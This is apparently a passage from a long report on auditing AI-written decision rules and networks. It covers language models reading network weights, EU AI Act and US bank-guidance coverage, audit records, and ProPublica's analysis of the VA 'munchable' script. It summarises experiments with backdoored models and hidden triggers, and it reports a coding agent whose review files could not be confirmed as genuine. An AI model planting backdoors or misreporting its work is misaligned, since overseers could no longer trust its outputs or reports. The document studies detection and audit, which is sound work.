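An accurate description of a model can still be misleading about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Much of what Astra had described correctly was noise the models had learned.

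Both studies come from the same two researchers and mostly test one language model. The audited models were small and took a short list of named inputs, and their flaws were simple and of known kinds. The studies do not show that the same methods could audit a language model that reads whole benefits applications. Such a model has far more weights, and an auditor can't raise "income" by 1,000 in a letter without deciding how to rewrite the letter.

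### The dispute over reading weights

Liu and Yang's studies followed a widely shared claim in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that frontier language models can "natively" read and write the weights of neural networks. Given only the weights of four small networks, Astra named the games they had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's weights. If this ability were general, learned weights might be about as easy to inspect as code.

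Within days, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the post presented two techniques as one. Astra had named the games from raw weights, but it had written Python programs to improve the language model. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) later argued in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the improvement was a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a network's internal signals in a chosen direction.

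Other critics thought the games were too easy to recognise. The prompt labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn the first layer of weights into a heatmap, in which the Breakout paddle appeared as a row along the bottom. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, pointed out that the evidence for reading small networks consisted of four games and three drawn shapes. Astra had also failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two language models had learned to flatter users.

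Willison (2026) was more impressed, and reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could also name games. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested that model more often in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and found it right in 50 of 132 attempts. It did much worse on networks with shuffled weights, where it was right in 17 of 116, but it was still too unreliable for an audit.

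Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed the original result for Astra, which identified the right game 12 times out of 12 but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on new games. From a network that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra recovered the positions of all nine holes, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and missed the action that hits them. It relied mostly on the input layer. Similarly, an auditor might learn that a benefits network uses time at the address, but not how.

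In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Claude Opus 5.5 and image networks of about 125,000 weights. The model worked out by arithmetic that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it mistook an accurate classifier of satellite images for one of animal photos, a description that would fit a famous public dataset. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on that dataset, the model still grouped related outputs correctly but misnamed them.

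Familiarity can't explain everything, though. Liu and Yang rewrote two small networks to change every weight without changing the predictions, and Astra still described the same relationships at nearly the same strength. It seems to do real calculations on small networks and to fail when there is too much arithmetic for one reply. A calculator removes that limit, so an auditor has little reason not to use one.

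An experiment by Goworek and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to auditing a language model in this way. They trained pairs of small models of 190 million weights each, and poisoned one of each pair so that a keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra, which could read the weight files but not run code, picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison was present throughout training, and in seven of ten when it came at the end. Random guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described the gibberish. An auditor would also rarely have a clean copy to compare with a suspect one.

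### Testing a network against a written protocol

An auditor with a precise specification may not need to understand the network. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide which requests for radiotherapy plans needed a physicist's attention. A protocol of four written rules determined the right answer for every request except those very close to a threshold.

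In some of the training data, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke the maximum-dose rule. The networks learned to escalate these requests because of the dose and missed every request that broke only the jaw rule. Test cases drawn from the same records would never have exposed this failure.

Claude Opus 5.5, given only the weights and the protocol, named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It was much worse at recognising sound networks, clearing only two of five without being forced to answer. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the more important result, because an auditor who can't say that nothing is wrong can't approve a model for use.

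They also ran 21 of their networks on about 400,000 generated requests and compared the answers with the protocol. This took 0.4 seconds and separated all 18 flawed networks from the three sound ones. They expect that formal verification could go further for a network this small, either proving that it follows the protocol or finding a request where it does not. Learned weights are not hard to audit when the network is small and somebody has written down the right answer for every input.

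Rare faults are harder to find by testing. Three of the networks had a hidden trigger that sent a request to automatic planning if it named a missing structure and the tumour target measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Only about one random request in 400 meets both conditions, so 150 random requests have a 31% chance of including at least one. Testing against the protocol still exposed these networks because they made hundreds of other errors, but a more careful attacker could avoid those errors. Theoretical work cited by Nusrat and Nusrat shows that someone can plant a fault in a network's weights that no efficient inspection will reveal.

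### Whether tested performance is enough

If testing finds faults that reading misses, an organisation might reasonably rely on tests alone. Radiotherapy departments already approve models by running them on cases with known answers. Medicine has long accepted treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

Another advantage of tests is that they work on every kind of artifact. Auditors can run a points table, an ensemble and a neural network on the same new cases and choose the most accurate, however well anyone can explain it. If a model makes no mistakes on n random cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 cases without a mistake would put it below about 0.1%.

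That guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 4% of the population, only about 120 of the 3,000 cases will come from it, and the limit for that group is 2.5%. The guarantee also assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the model will meet later. Nusrat and Nusrat cite chest X-ray classifiers that learned to recognise a metal marker on the patient instead of the disease. Such a classifier would score well in a test at the same hospital but could fail wherever staff use the marker differently. The assumption is safer when testing a drug like aspirin, because the human body stays much the same from year to year, than when testing a model that processes benefits applications, because the office can change its form overnight.

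The test must also use the model exactly as it will run. Several of the radiotherapy networks that Opus 5.5 had repaired passed every check, then failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that makes networks run faster. Most sent every request to automatic planning, including those that needed a physicist.

Rudin objects that people can't see what a black box leaves out, and better test results do not change that. An average error rate would not help a defendant argue that a score leaves out something relevant about the case, and a surrogate with 128 terms would help little.

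Tested performance seems sufficient when the test cases cover situations that were rare or absent in training and the right answers come from a source other than the records that trained the model. The radiotherapy protocol met both requirements. Few predictions about people do, and for the rest an auditor needs some understanding of the model to know what to test. An auditor who reads the address condition in the benefits program can see a reason to collect data on recent immigrants, but an auditor of a network would first have to search for affected groups.

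The network that underestimated deaths among women farmers would have passed an ordinary test, because the test patients' records would have been missing the same deaths. Querying the network could show that it treated these women differently, but showing that its predictions were wrong would require a better count of the deaths.

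## Whether the law covers a fixed rule that an AI wrote

Many organisations will check a rule thoroughly only if a law requires it or a supervisor expects it. Some of the most relevant duties apply only to an "AI system" or a "model". A three-line benefits program looks like neither, even if an AI system chose every number in it. Whether it counts as either depends on how the European Union's AI Act defines "AI system" and how US regulators' guidance to banks defines "model".

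### The EU's definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies or other legal bodies.

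A benefits program that an official writes by hand is therefore outside the Act. If a language model worked out the conditions from past applications, the recital's exclusion does not cover the program, because the rule was not defined solely by people. But the program counts as an AI system only if it also meets the definition in Article 3(1).

The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, adopted in July 2025 as C(2025) 5053. The guidelines are not binding (paragraph 7), and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the Act.

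Most parts of the definition exclude very little. Adaptiveness is optional (paragraph 23). A system has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself from data a person typed in (paragraph 18), as the benefits program does. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* objects that most programs run automatically once someone has written them. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, 2026) examines each part and finds that inference is one of the few that help separate AI from other software.

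The term "machine-based" could exclude a checklist that someone scores by hand. According to the Commission, AI systems are developed with machines and run on machines (paragraph 11). A nurse who adds up an AgentScore checklist from memory is not running it on a machine. The same checklist could therefore be an AI system in the hospital's software but not on a laminated card.

### The argument that the Act covers a generated rule

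The argument for coverage has five premises:

1. Inference can happen while someone is building the system. The Commission does not require every part of the definition to be present both before and after deployment (paragraph 10), and it reads "infers how" as a reference to the building phase (paragraph 29).
2. Working out a rule from past cases is inference. Recital 12 includes an ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and a program is an algorithm.
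3. The generator uses an AI technique. Language models are a form of machine learning, and the Commission also lists inductive programming and search methods (paragraph 39).
4. The exclusion for "basic data processing" does not apply. It requires fixed, human-programmed rules and no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of the system's life (paragraph 46).
5. The program's outputs are recommendations or decisions that can affect the world outside it.

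The Commission's mention of inductive programming is especially helpful to this argument. Inductive programming software searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Given a family tree and a list of grandparents, for instance, it can work out that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. The rules it produces are usually short, exact and readable, much like CLIPPER's. It would be odd for the Commission to list this technique if a readable rule could never be an AI system.

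A court could still decide that inference during building is not enough. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) points out that the wording of Article 3(1) suggests that inference takes place when the system is in use. The benefits program then only compares three numbers with three limits, which is not inference. But a neural network with frozen weights also applies a fixed function to each new case, and the Act plainly covers trained networks. The Commission's reading also has some support in Recital 12, which mentions techniques that enable inference "while building an AI system".

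### The argument against coverage

Opponents of coverage can point to the finished program, because paragraph 61 of the Commission's text bases coverage on a system's "specific architecture and functionality". If an official and a language model independently wrote the same three lines, both programs would give any applicant the same result, so it seems arbitrary to regulate only one of them.

However, the two programs may need different oversight. The official can explain why the income limit is 12,000, but the model may have picked its limit by luck or from a handful of cases, and the code wouldn't show that. The Commission's question about learning "at any stage" would also make little sense if only the finished code mattered.

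A more serious difficulty is that a broad reading would cover almost all new software. Suppose an official dictates the sentence about income, address and deadlines, and a language model turns it into Python. The official has still defined the rule. If having a model write the code were enough to put a program outside Recital 12's exclusion, most new software at the leading AI companies would be outside it, including programs that only sort a list. The word "defined" in the recital gives a court a good reason to reject the broad reading.

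Even dictated rules can contain choices that no person made. The official's sentence doesn't mention blank address fields, so the program treats them however the model coded it to. A lawyer could argue that the rule was therefore not defined "solely" by people, although it would be strange if a single default value brought the whole program under the Act. The office can avoid the argument by deciding how to treat blanks before it asks for the code.

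No court or authority appears to have addressed AI-written rules directly. The closest academic discussion is in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024). It treats a system that infers how to decide asylum claims as covered by the Act, and one that applies human-defined rules as not covered. A fixed rule that a model worked out has features of both systems. It is applied as directly as the human-defined rules, but no human defined it.

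The Commission's examples do not always help. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in them and says they magnify the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules. For example, the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, even though human experts supplied their rules (paragraph 39). Those systems used an inference engine, a program that combines rules to reach a conclusion. On that basis, a benefits law encoded in the logic language Prolog might count as an AI system while the same law in ordinary `if` statements does not.

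### Logistic regression and simple predictions

A rule that software fitted to data could still fall under one of the Commission's exceptions. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". At first sight, this exempts logistic regression itself and many scoring rules.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disputes that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), which argues that paragraph 42 concerns only systems for improving optimisation. Paragraph 45 distinguishes those from systems that adjust a model for making decisions. A regression that evaluates people for benefits is the second kind. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude software that speeds up fitting a regression, not the regression itself.

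Villalobos-Quesada's test case is SPIDeRR, a logistic regression that estimates a person's risk of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the inputs, software estimated the weights from patient data, and the weights stay fixed in use. As with an AI-written rule, any inference about how to decide happened before anyone used the system. If the Act covers such a system, it should also cover the founder-screening rules, which get their coefficients from a logistic regression.

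Paragraph 49, which is harder to interpret, excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission's examples are very simple, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A benefits rule with a lift of 3 does more than an average, which would give every applicant the same risk.

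But the Commission sets no performance threshold, and some people would call logistic regression a basic statistical method. Logistic regression ranked hospital patients about as well as AgentScore's checklists. A wide reading of paragraph 49 would therefore exclude from the Act a checklist that GPT-5 helped to write, because a much simpler method works about as well.

ICCL calls the performance test an excuse for leaving out AI techniques. It also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long use of a method may show that it is only basic data processing. Both criticisms seem right. Under the performance test, a less accurate rule is more likely to escape regulation, and an office might have to build a rival model to find out whether the Act applies. ICCL was responding to the February 2025 version, but the Commission kept the disputed wording in July.

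### When people and models share the work

The arguments for coverage are stronger when an AI system worked out what the rule should be, and weaker when it only translated a person's decision into code. Applied to the benefits office, they suggest the following:

| How the office gets its rule | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|
| An official defines the rule and writes the code | No |
| An official defines the rule completely and a model writes the code | Probably not |
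| A model finds the conditions and limits in past applications | Probably |
| A model finds them, and an official changes one limit | Probably |
| AutoML software fits 300 decision trees to past applications | Yes |
| Fixed code asks a language model to judge facts in each case | Yes |

Human approval alone probably doesn't change the answer. An official who reads and signs a model's rule has accepted responsibility for it, but "solely" is hard to reconcile with a rule whose conditions came from a model. The answer is less clear if the official treats the model's rule as a suggestion, investigates each condition and writes a new rule. Records of that work would be useful evidence, since the final code could look the same either way.

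A court could take a narrower view of the third and fourth rows, particularly for a short rule that performs no better than a simple statistical method. An office with a rule in either row would take a risk by relying on the exceptions without legal advice.

### What follows for high-risk uses

Classifying a system as AI has few consequences on its own. The Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems (paragraph 63). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits (point 5(a) of Annex III) and assessing their creditworthiness.

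The Act exempts some preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, but not if the system profiles people. The benefits office might argue that its flag is exempt because it only prepares a file for a caseworker, who makes the decision. But the flag uses someone's income, moves and missed deadlines to predict errors, which is probably profiling.

If the flag is high-risk, the duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping technical documentation and logs, allowing human oversight, and testing accuracy. An office that had the rule made for its own use would probably be the "provider", the party with most of these duties, even if it has no programmers. The documentation for a generated rule should include the design choices and test data that are missing from the code.

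Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission mentions a transitional clause for systems in service before 2 August 2026. That date matches the original timetable, so an office with an older rule should check the cut-off in the amended Act.

The Act's definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with its bans on certain practices. Data protection and equality law, including some rights to an explanation, can still apply to a rule that falls outside the definition.

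### What US banking guidance counts as a model

US bank regulators supervise "model risk", the danger of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, gives the same definition.

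The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories to process input data into quantitative estimates". It excludes generative and agentic AI models because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance would cover an AutoML ensemble that predicts loan defaults.

The new definition excludes fixed rules only if there are "no statistical, economic, or financial theories underpinning their design or use", a condition that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell quotes in full. Some summaries suggest that the exclusion covers every fixed rule. For instance, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* describes the definition as excluding "deterministic, rule-based processes".

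That condition makes a large difference for generated rules. A bank's program that refuses loans to anyone under 18 applies a legal limit and needs no statistics. But if a harness tested hundreds of income limits against past defaults and kept the one that predicted best, statistical theory underpins the rule's design. This exclusion then doesn't remove the rule from the guidance, even though the rule is as deterministic as the age limit.

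The rule must also meet the main definition, which a short program might not. The agencies do not explain how complicated a "complex" method has to be. A points table that gives a default rate for each total clearly produces a quantitative estimate, but it is less clear that a yes/no flag does. Sullivan & Cromwell think the agencies wanted the narrower definition to cover fewer systems, which would favour excluding the shortest rules.

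| Rule that a bank might use | Is it a model under the guidance? |
|---|---|
| A program that applies a legal age limit | No |
| A yes/no program with limits chosen from past defaults | Unclear |
| A points table fitted to past defaults, with a risk for each total | Probably, if it is complex enough |
| A yes/no program that a language model wrote from general knowledge | Probably not |

### A gap between the two exclusions

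As an example of the rule in the last row of the table, suppose a bank asks a language model for a lending rule, provides no past loans and receives four conditions. The language model is out of scope because it is generative AI. That exclusion doesn't apply to the finished rule, which doesn't generate anything, but the rule is probably out of scope too because it is deterministic and nobody used statistics to design it.

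A supervisor could object that the conditions rest on economic theories that the model learned in training. The agencies don't say whether a theory counts if nobody at the bank chose it or can state it. The bank's use of the rule could also bring it closer to the definition, for example if the bank treats the number of conditions met as an estimate of default risk.

This gap is awkward because the rules that fall into it have the least evidence behind them. AgentScore's checklists did little better than chance without statistical filters and feedback. A bank that tests its conditions on past loans gets a better rule, but that rule is also more likely to count as a "model" under the guidance.

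Whether a rule falls within the guidance's scope matters less in practice than the definitions suggest. The guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following it. For rules within its scope, the agencies recommend checking the design, comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring performance over time. They also recommend a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

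The agencies still expect a bank to use its ordinary risk management to choose controls for a rule, or any other tool, that the guidance doesn't cover. They can also act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly. Laws against discrimination in lending apply whether a person, a regression or a language model chose the rule's conditions.

The agencies also withdrew older guidance that dealt more directly with scoring rules. The OCC's bulletin rescinds its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which included an appendix on safety and compliance. A bank that uses a points table written by an AI now has only the general principles to work from.

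### How examiners may treat the rule

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new document is better suited to generative or agentic models. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at.

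The framework partly fills the gap. It doesn't mention rules that a language model writes and that then run without the model, but a bank that gets its lending rules this way is using generative AI for credit decisions, so an examiner could reasonably ask how the bank instructed the model and tested the result. The OCC also suggests judging risk by the possible consequences rather than by technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, a four-line rule that refuses loans could deserve more attention than a chatbot that summarises meetings.

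The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. However, examiners may consider where a system came from and how well the bank can explain it. A bank that kept only the finished code would struggle to answer questions about the code's origin.

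In April, the agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on model risk, particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so. They could use the request to say whether a rule written by generative AI is a model, and whether the answer depends on how the bank tested it.

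## Who can carry out the audit

Anyone who audits an AI-written rule needs access, skill and independence. Access means being able to inspect the rule, run it and see how the generator produced it. A bank examiner can ask where a lending rule came from, for example, but the answer helps only if the bank kept the right records and the examiner can interpret them. Skill means understanding the field as well as the software, because a programmer may not know that a plane is due for maintenance when it reaches either of two limits. Independence means that the auditor loses nothing by reporting a fault.

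### What each possible auditor lacks

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that commissioned the rule | Full | Knows the task, perhaps not the methods | None |
| Internal validator | Nearly full | Usually good on methods | Partial, since the employer is the same |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Good on methods, often weaker on the field | Partial, since the client pays |
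| Regulator | Can demand records where the law allows | Varies, with many organisations to supervise | Usually strong |
| Researchers and journalists | Little without publication or a leak | Can recruit experts | Strong |
| Person affected | Their own data and an explanation | Knows their own case | Separate from the office, but has a stake in the result |
| Another AI system | Whatever its user provides | Fast, but uneven on the field | No career at stake, but may share the generator's errors |

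The team that commissioned the benefits rule can look up almost anything about it. But it would be judging its own work, so it should test the rule and let someone else approve it. An internal validator is better placed to approve the rule, but needs the seniority that the US banking guidance recommends. A validator who reports to the head of the benefits programme might find the problem with the address condition and still be unable to delay the launch.

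A paid auditor can examine only what the contract covers. If the office asks whether the code matches the specification, the auditor can truthfully answer yes without looking at how the rule affects immigrants. The office also decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so the firm may hesitate to criticize it. The office can reduce both problems by letting the auditor choose the test cases and publish the findings.

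It is usually better to start with an independent auditor and supply access and expertise, because independence is the hardest of the three to add later. An office can open its records to an outsider in a day and pay for missing expertise, but it can't make its own project team independent.

### The records behind the rule

The finished rule contains little of its own history, so an auditor has to ask for other records. Each can expose faults that the code does not show:

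| Record | Example of a fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with any standing instructions | An official asked for as many flags as possible |
| The generator's name, version and settings | Other rules from the same version have a known bug |
| Rejected candidates and their scores | The accuracy figure is inflated, or a gentler rule did equally well |
| The training data and the source of each field | A limit rests on two people, or a column gives away the outcome |
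| Test cases and raw results | Nobody tested exactly two missed deadlines |
| Later edits, with dates, authors and reasons | Someone changed a limit after the audit |

Rejected candidate rules can reveal a choice that nobody knew they were making. Suppose that, in the past files, an income limit of 12,000 caught one more error than a limit of 11,000 but flagged 140 more people. A generator that scored rules mainly on errors caught would keep the higher limit. But the extra error could easily be luck, and an official who saw both options might well choose the lower limit.

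The generator's version helps the office trace faults, much as a batch number does for a medicine. If the office learns that one version of a model treated blank dates as zero, it can check every rule that version wrote for the same fault. It also has to keep the original output, since it probably can't recreate a rule by running the prompt again, especially after the supplier retires that version. To confirm that the rule in use is the one the auditor examined, the office can store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone edits a single character.

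Raw results matter because a tidy record can hide how it was produced. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) checked the files from 900 AI reviews before analysing them. An AI coding agent had transcribed 360 of the reviews without keeping the reviewer's original output. In one run, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that the reviews in that run were genuine and excluded it.

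Another 14 reviews had crashed or produced unreadable output, but the scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing. In an audit of a working rule, the same mistake would record a check that didn't work as a clean result.

### Giving reasons for a limit that nobody chose

Records can show where a limit came from without giving a good reason for it. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* explains why this matters by comparing decision criteria with the rules that public agencies make. In large decision systems, agenda setters choose goals, rulemakers turn them into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. Each group relies on explanations from the others.

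For the benefits office, the legislature sets the goal of paying people correctly, and caseworkers decide individual files. Choosing an income limit of 12,000 is rulemaking, even if a generator chose it during a search. US federal agencies generally have to explain the regulations they make and let the public comment on them. If a generator chose the limit, the legislature can explain the goal and a caseworker can explain how the limit applies to a file, but there may be nobody who can explain why the limit is 12,000 rather than 11,000.

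Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because human thinking is hidden and prone to bias and error, and that it doesn't expect them to describe their thought processes accurately. On this view, the common reply that people are black boxes too misses the point.

On this view, an official can give a reason for the limit without knowing how the model found it. For example, the official might show that errors in a random sample of files were twice as common below 12,000 as above it, and that the law already uses that figure elsewhere. Other people can check both claims. If the official cannot find such a reason, the office should choose a different limit.

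Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for an audit. The model can produce a plausible justification for almost any number, and its explanation may leave out important factors. For example, CLIPPER's comment above its census rule left out the age limit the model added.

Reasons also help with unusual cases. Strandburg points out that rulemakers normally try to imagine how a rule could go wrong, and often let adjudicators make exceptions. Officials can imagine this much more easily for a short generated rule than for an opaque model, because they can read the rule's conditions. But to judge an exception, they may also need to know the reason for a condition. A court can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing its basis, but a judge has to know why the guidelines recommend a sentence to depart from it sensibly.

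Suppose the program flags a low-income applicant who moved two months ago after a fire. If the caseworker knows that the address condition exists because people often forget to update their rent after moving, they can check the rent and release the file. Otherwise, the caseworker can only follow the flag or ignore it.

The reasons should cover the choice of outcome as well as the limits. In Strandburg's example, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but the available data record arrests for any crime. A limit that predicts arrests well may still be a poor guide to whether the defendant will commit a serious crime.

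In 2019, Strandburg concluded that for complex machine-learning models, information about a tool's design and use can serve many of the purposes of a conventional explanation. This is more encouraging for generated rules, which are often short, but it assumes that the information exists. Strandburg cites an earlier proposal that governments should create records of how their algorithms work, or require suppliers to do so. The benefits office should put this requirement in the contract, because a supplier may otherwise have discarded the rejected candidate rules by the time an auditor asks for them.

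### What an affected person can demand

The applicant has the strongest reason to look for a mistake but usually sees very little of the system. EU data protection law gives people some access. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case that began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

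According to the Court of Justice, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The data protection site datenschutz-notizen adds that abstract explanations and general principles are not enough either.

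A readable program therefore still needs an explanation in ordinary language. Suppose an applicant has an income of 11,400, has lived at the address for three months and has missed one deadline. The office could write:

> We used your declared income, your time at your address and your missed reporting deadlines. We selected your application for review because your income is under 12,000 and you have been at your address for less than six months. We would not have selected it if your income had been 12,000 or more, or if you had been at your address for at least six months.

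The applicant may notice that the office has the wrong moving date, which an auditor who has only the code could not discover. But the letter doesn't show why the limit is 12,000 or whether the rule selects immigrants more often. An advice organisation that collected hundreds of these letters might notice a pattern, but would still need data on people the rule did not select.

The right is also limited to automated decisions, so the benefits office might argue that the right doesn't cover its flag, because a caseworker makes the decision. That argument would be weaker if caseworkers nearly always followed the flag.

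Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person requesting it may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to information that would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court can therefore examine the formula even if the person never sees it, but it needs enough skill to judge whether the company's explanation matches the formula.

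The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send notices explaining credit refusals. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* describes guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) under which a lender remains responsible for these notices even when another company supplies the model. A bank that uses a generated rule therefore needs to know which conditions led to each refusal. This is simple for a four-line program, but for a model that averages 300 decision trees, the bank would have to work out which inputs mattered most.

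An applicant who is given an accurate reason may still have little to challenge. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, since 21 July 2026, the regulation that implements the Act no longer includes the "effects test", which could make a neutral-looking practice unlawful because of its unequal effects. Cooley does not list the notices among the three main changes. A bank might correctly tell an applicant that the reason was a short time at their address, but the applicant could no longer use the regulation's effects test to challenge that condition as a proxy. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the changes gut the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

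### What outsiders found in the Veterans Affairs script

Journalists have no right to inspect a rule, but a source can give them more access than an applicant would get. In 2025, ProPublica obtained a script that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used to select contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for possible cancellation. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in healthcare or government, had finished the first version on his second day at DOGE. The script labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts the VA could cancel.

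Lavingia used AI to help write the script, although ProPublica does not identify which lines it wrote. When the script ran, older OpenAI models read each contract, extracted details such as its value and decided whether it was "munchable". The verdicts therefore depended on a model's judgment of each contract, not on a fixed rule. At least some of the models' instructions came from people, since Lavingia attributed one section to analysis by himself and other DOGE staff.

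Lavingia published a version of the script on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in late March 2025. That alone would have let any expert find faults in the prompts. But GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, from a network of investigative journalists, explains that ProPublica's source also supplied results and the flagged contracts. The reporters then had about half a dozen experts in AI and procurement examine the material. Each kind of access revealed something different:

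| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Code and prompts | The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and important terms had no definition |
| The model's answers | It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each |
| Contracts and public records | Some of those contracts were worth only thousands of dollars, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged ones |
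| Interviews | Lavingia thought a colleague had probably wanted the script to flag more |

One example required both the model's answers and the contracts. The model found no information about a contract and marked every field "not found", but it flagged the contract anyway, assuming it was for administrative or support services. The contract actually covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients safely.

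The prompts also contained traces of earlier edits. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past mistakes dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. A list of outputs would not show this fault in the process. If the benefits office corrected its rule only when the rule missed an error, and never when it flagged someone wrongly, the rule would probably flag more people after each revision.

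Even so, the reporters could not establish how much the script had influenced the cancellations. Lavingia said VA staff had corrected the wrong values and people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The department also said its employees carried out multiple reviews, but many staff told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to ProPublica. An inspector inside government may be able to get the decision records that outsiders lacked.

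The outsiders' work would have been easier if the script had used a fixed rule to select contracts by recorded facts such as value and type of service. Anyone could then have run it on public contract data and seen which contracts it picked.

### Whether a second AI system is independent

An AI reviewer costs little to run and doesn't need to please a manager. It can also be effective. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found nearly every flaw planted in small clinical models. But an AI reviewer may have learned the same errors as the generator. In AgentScore, a separate call to a language model approved the condition that subtracts a point when a patient's creatinine is too high.

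If two reviewers examine the same rules, the share of faults that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose there are 100 faults and each reviewer misses 20% of them. If the reviewers are independent, the second misses 20% of the first reviewer's misses, so both miss 4. If they have similar blind spots, the second might miss 60% of them, and both miss 12:

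| | Independent | Similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Faults both reviewers find | 64 | 72 |
| Faults only one reviewer finds | 32 | 16 |
| Faults both miss | 4 | 12 |

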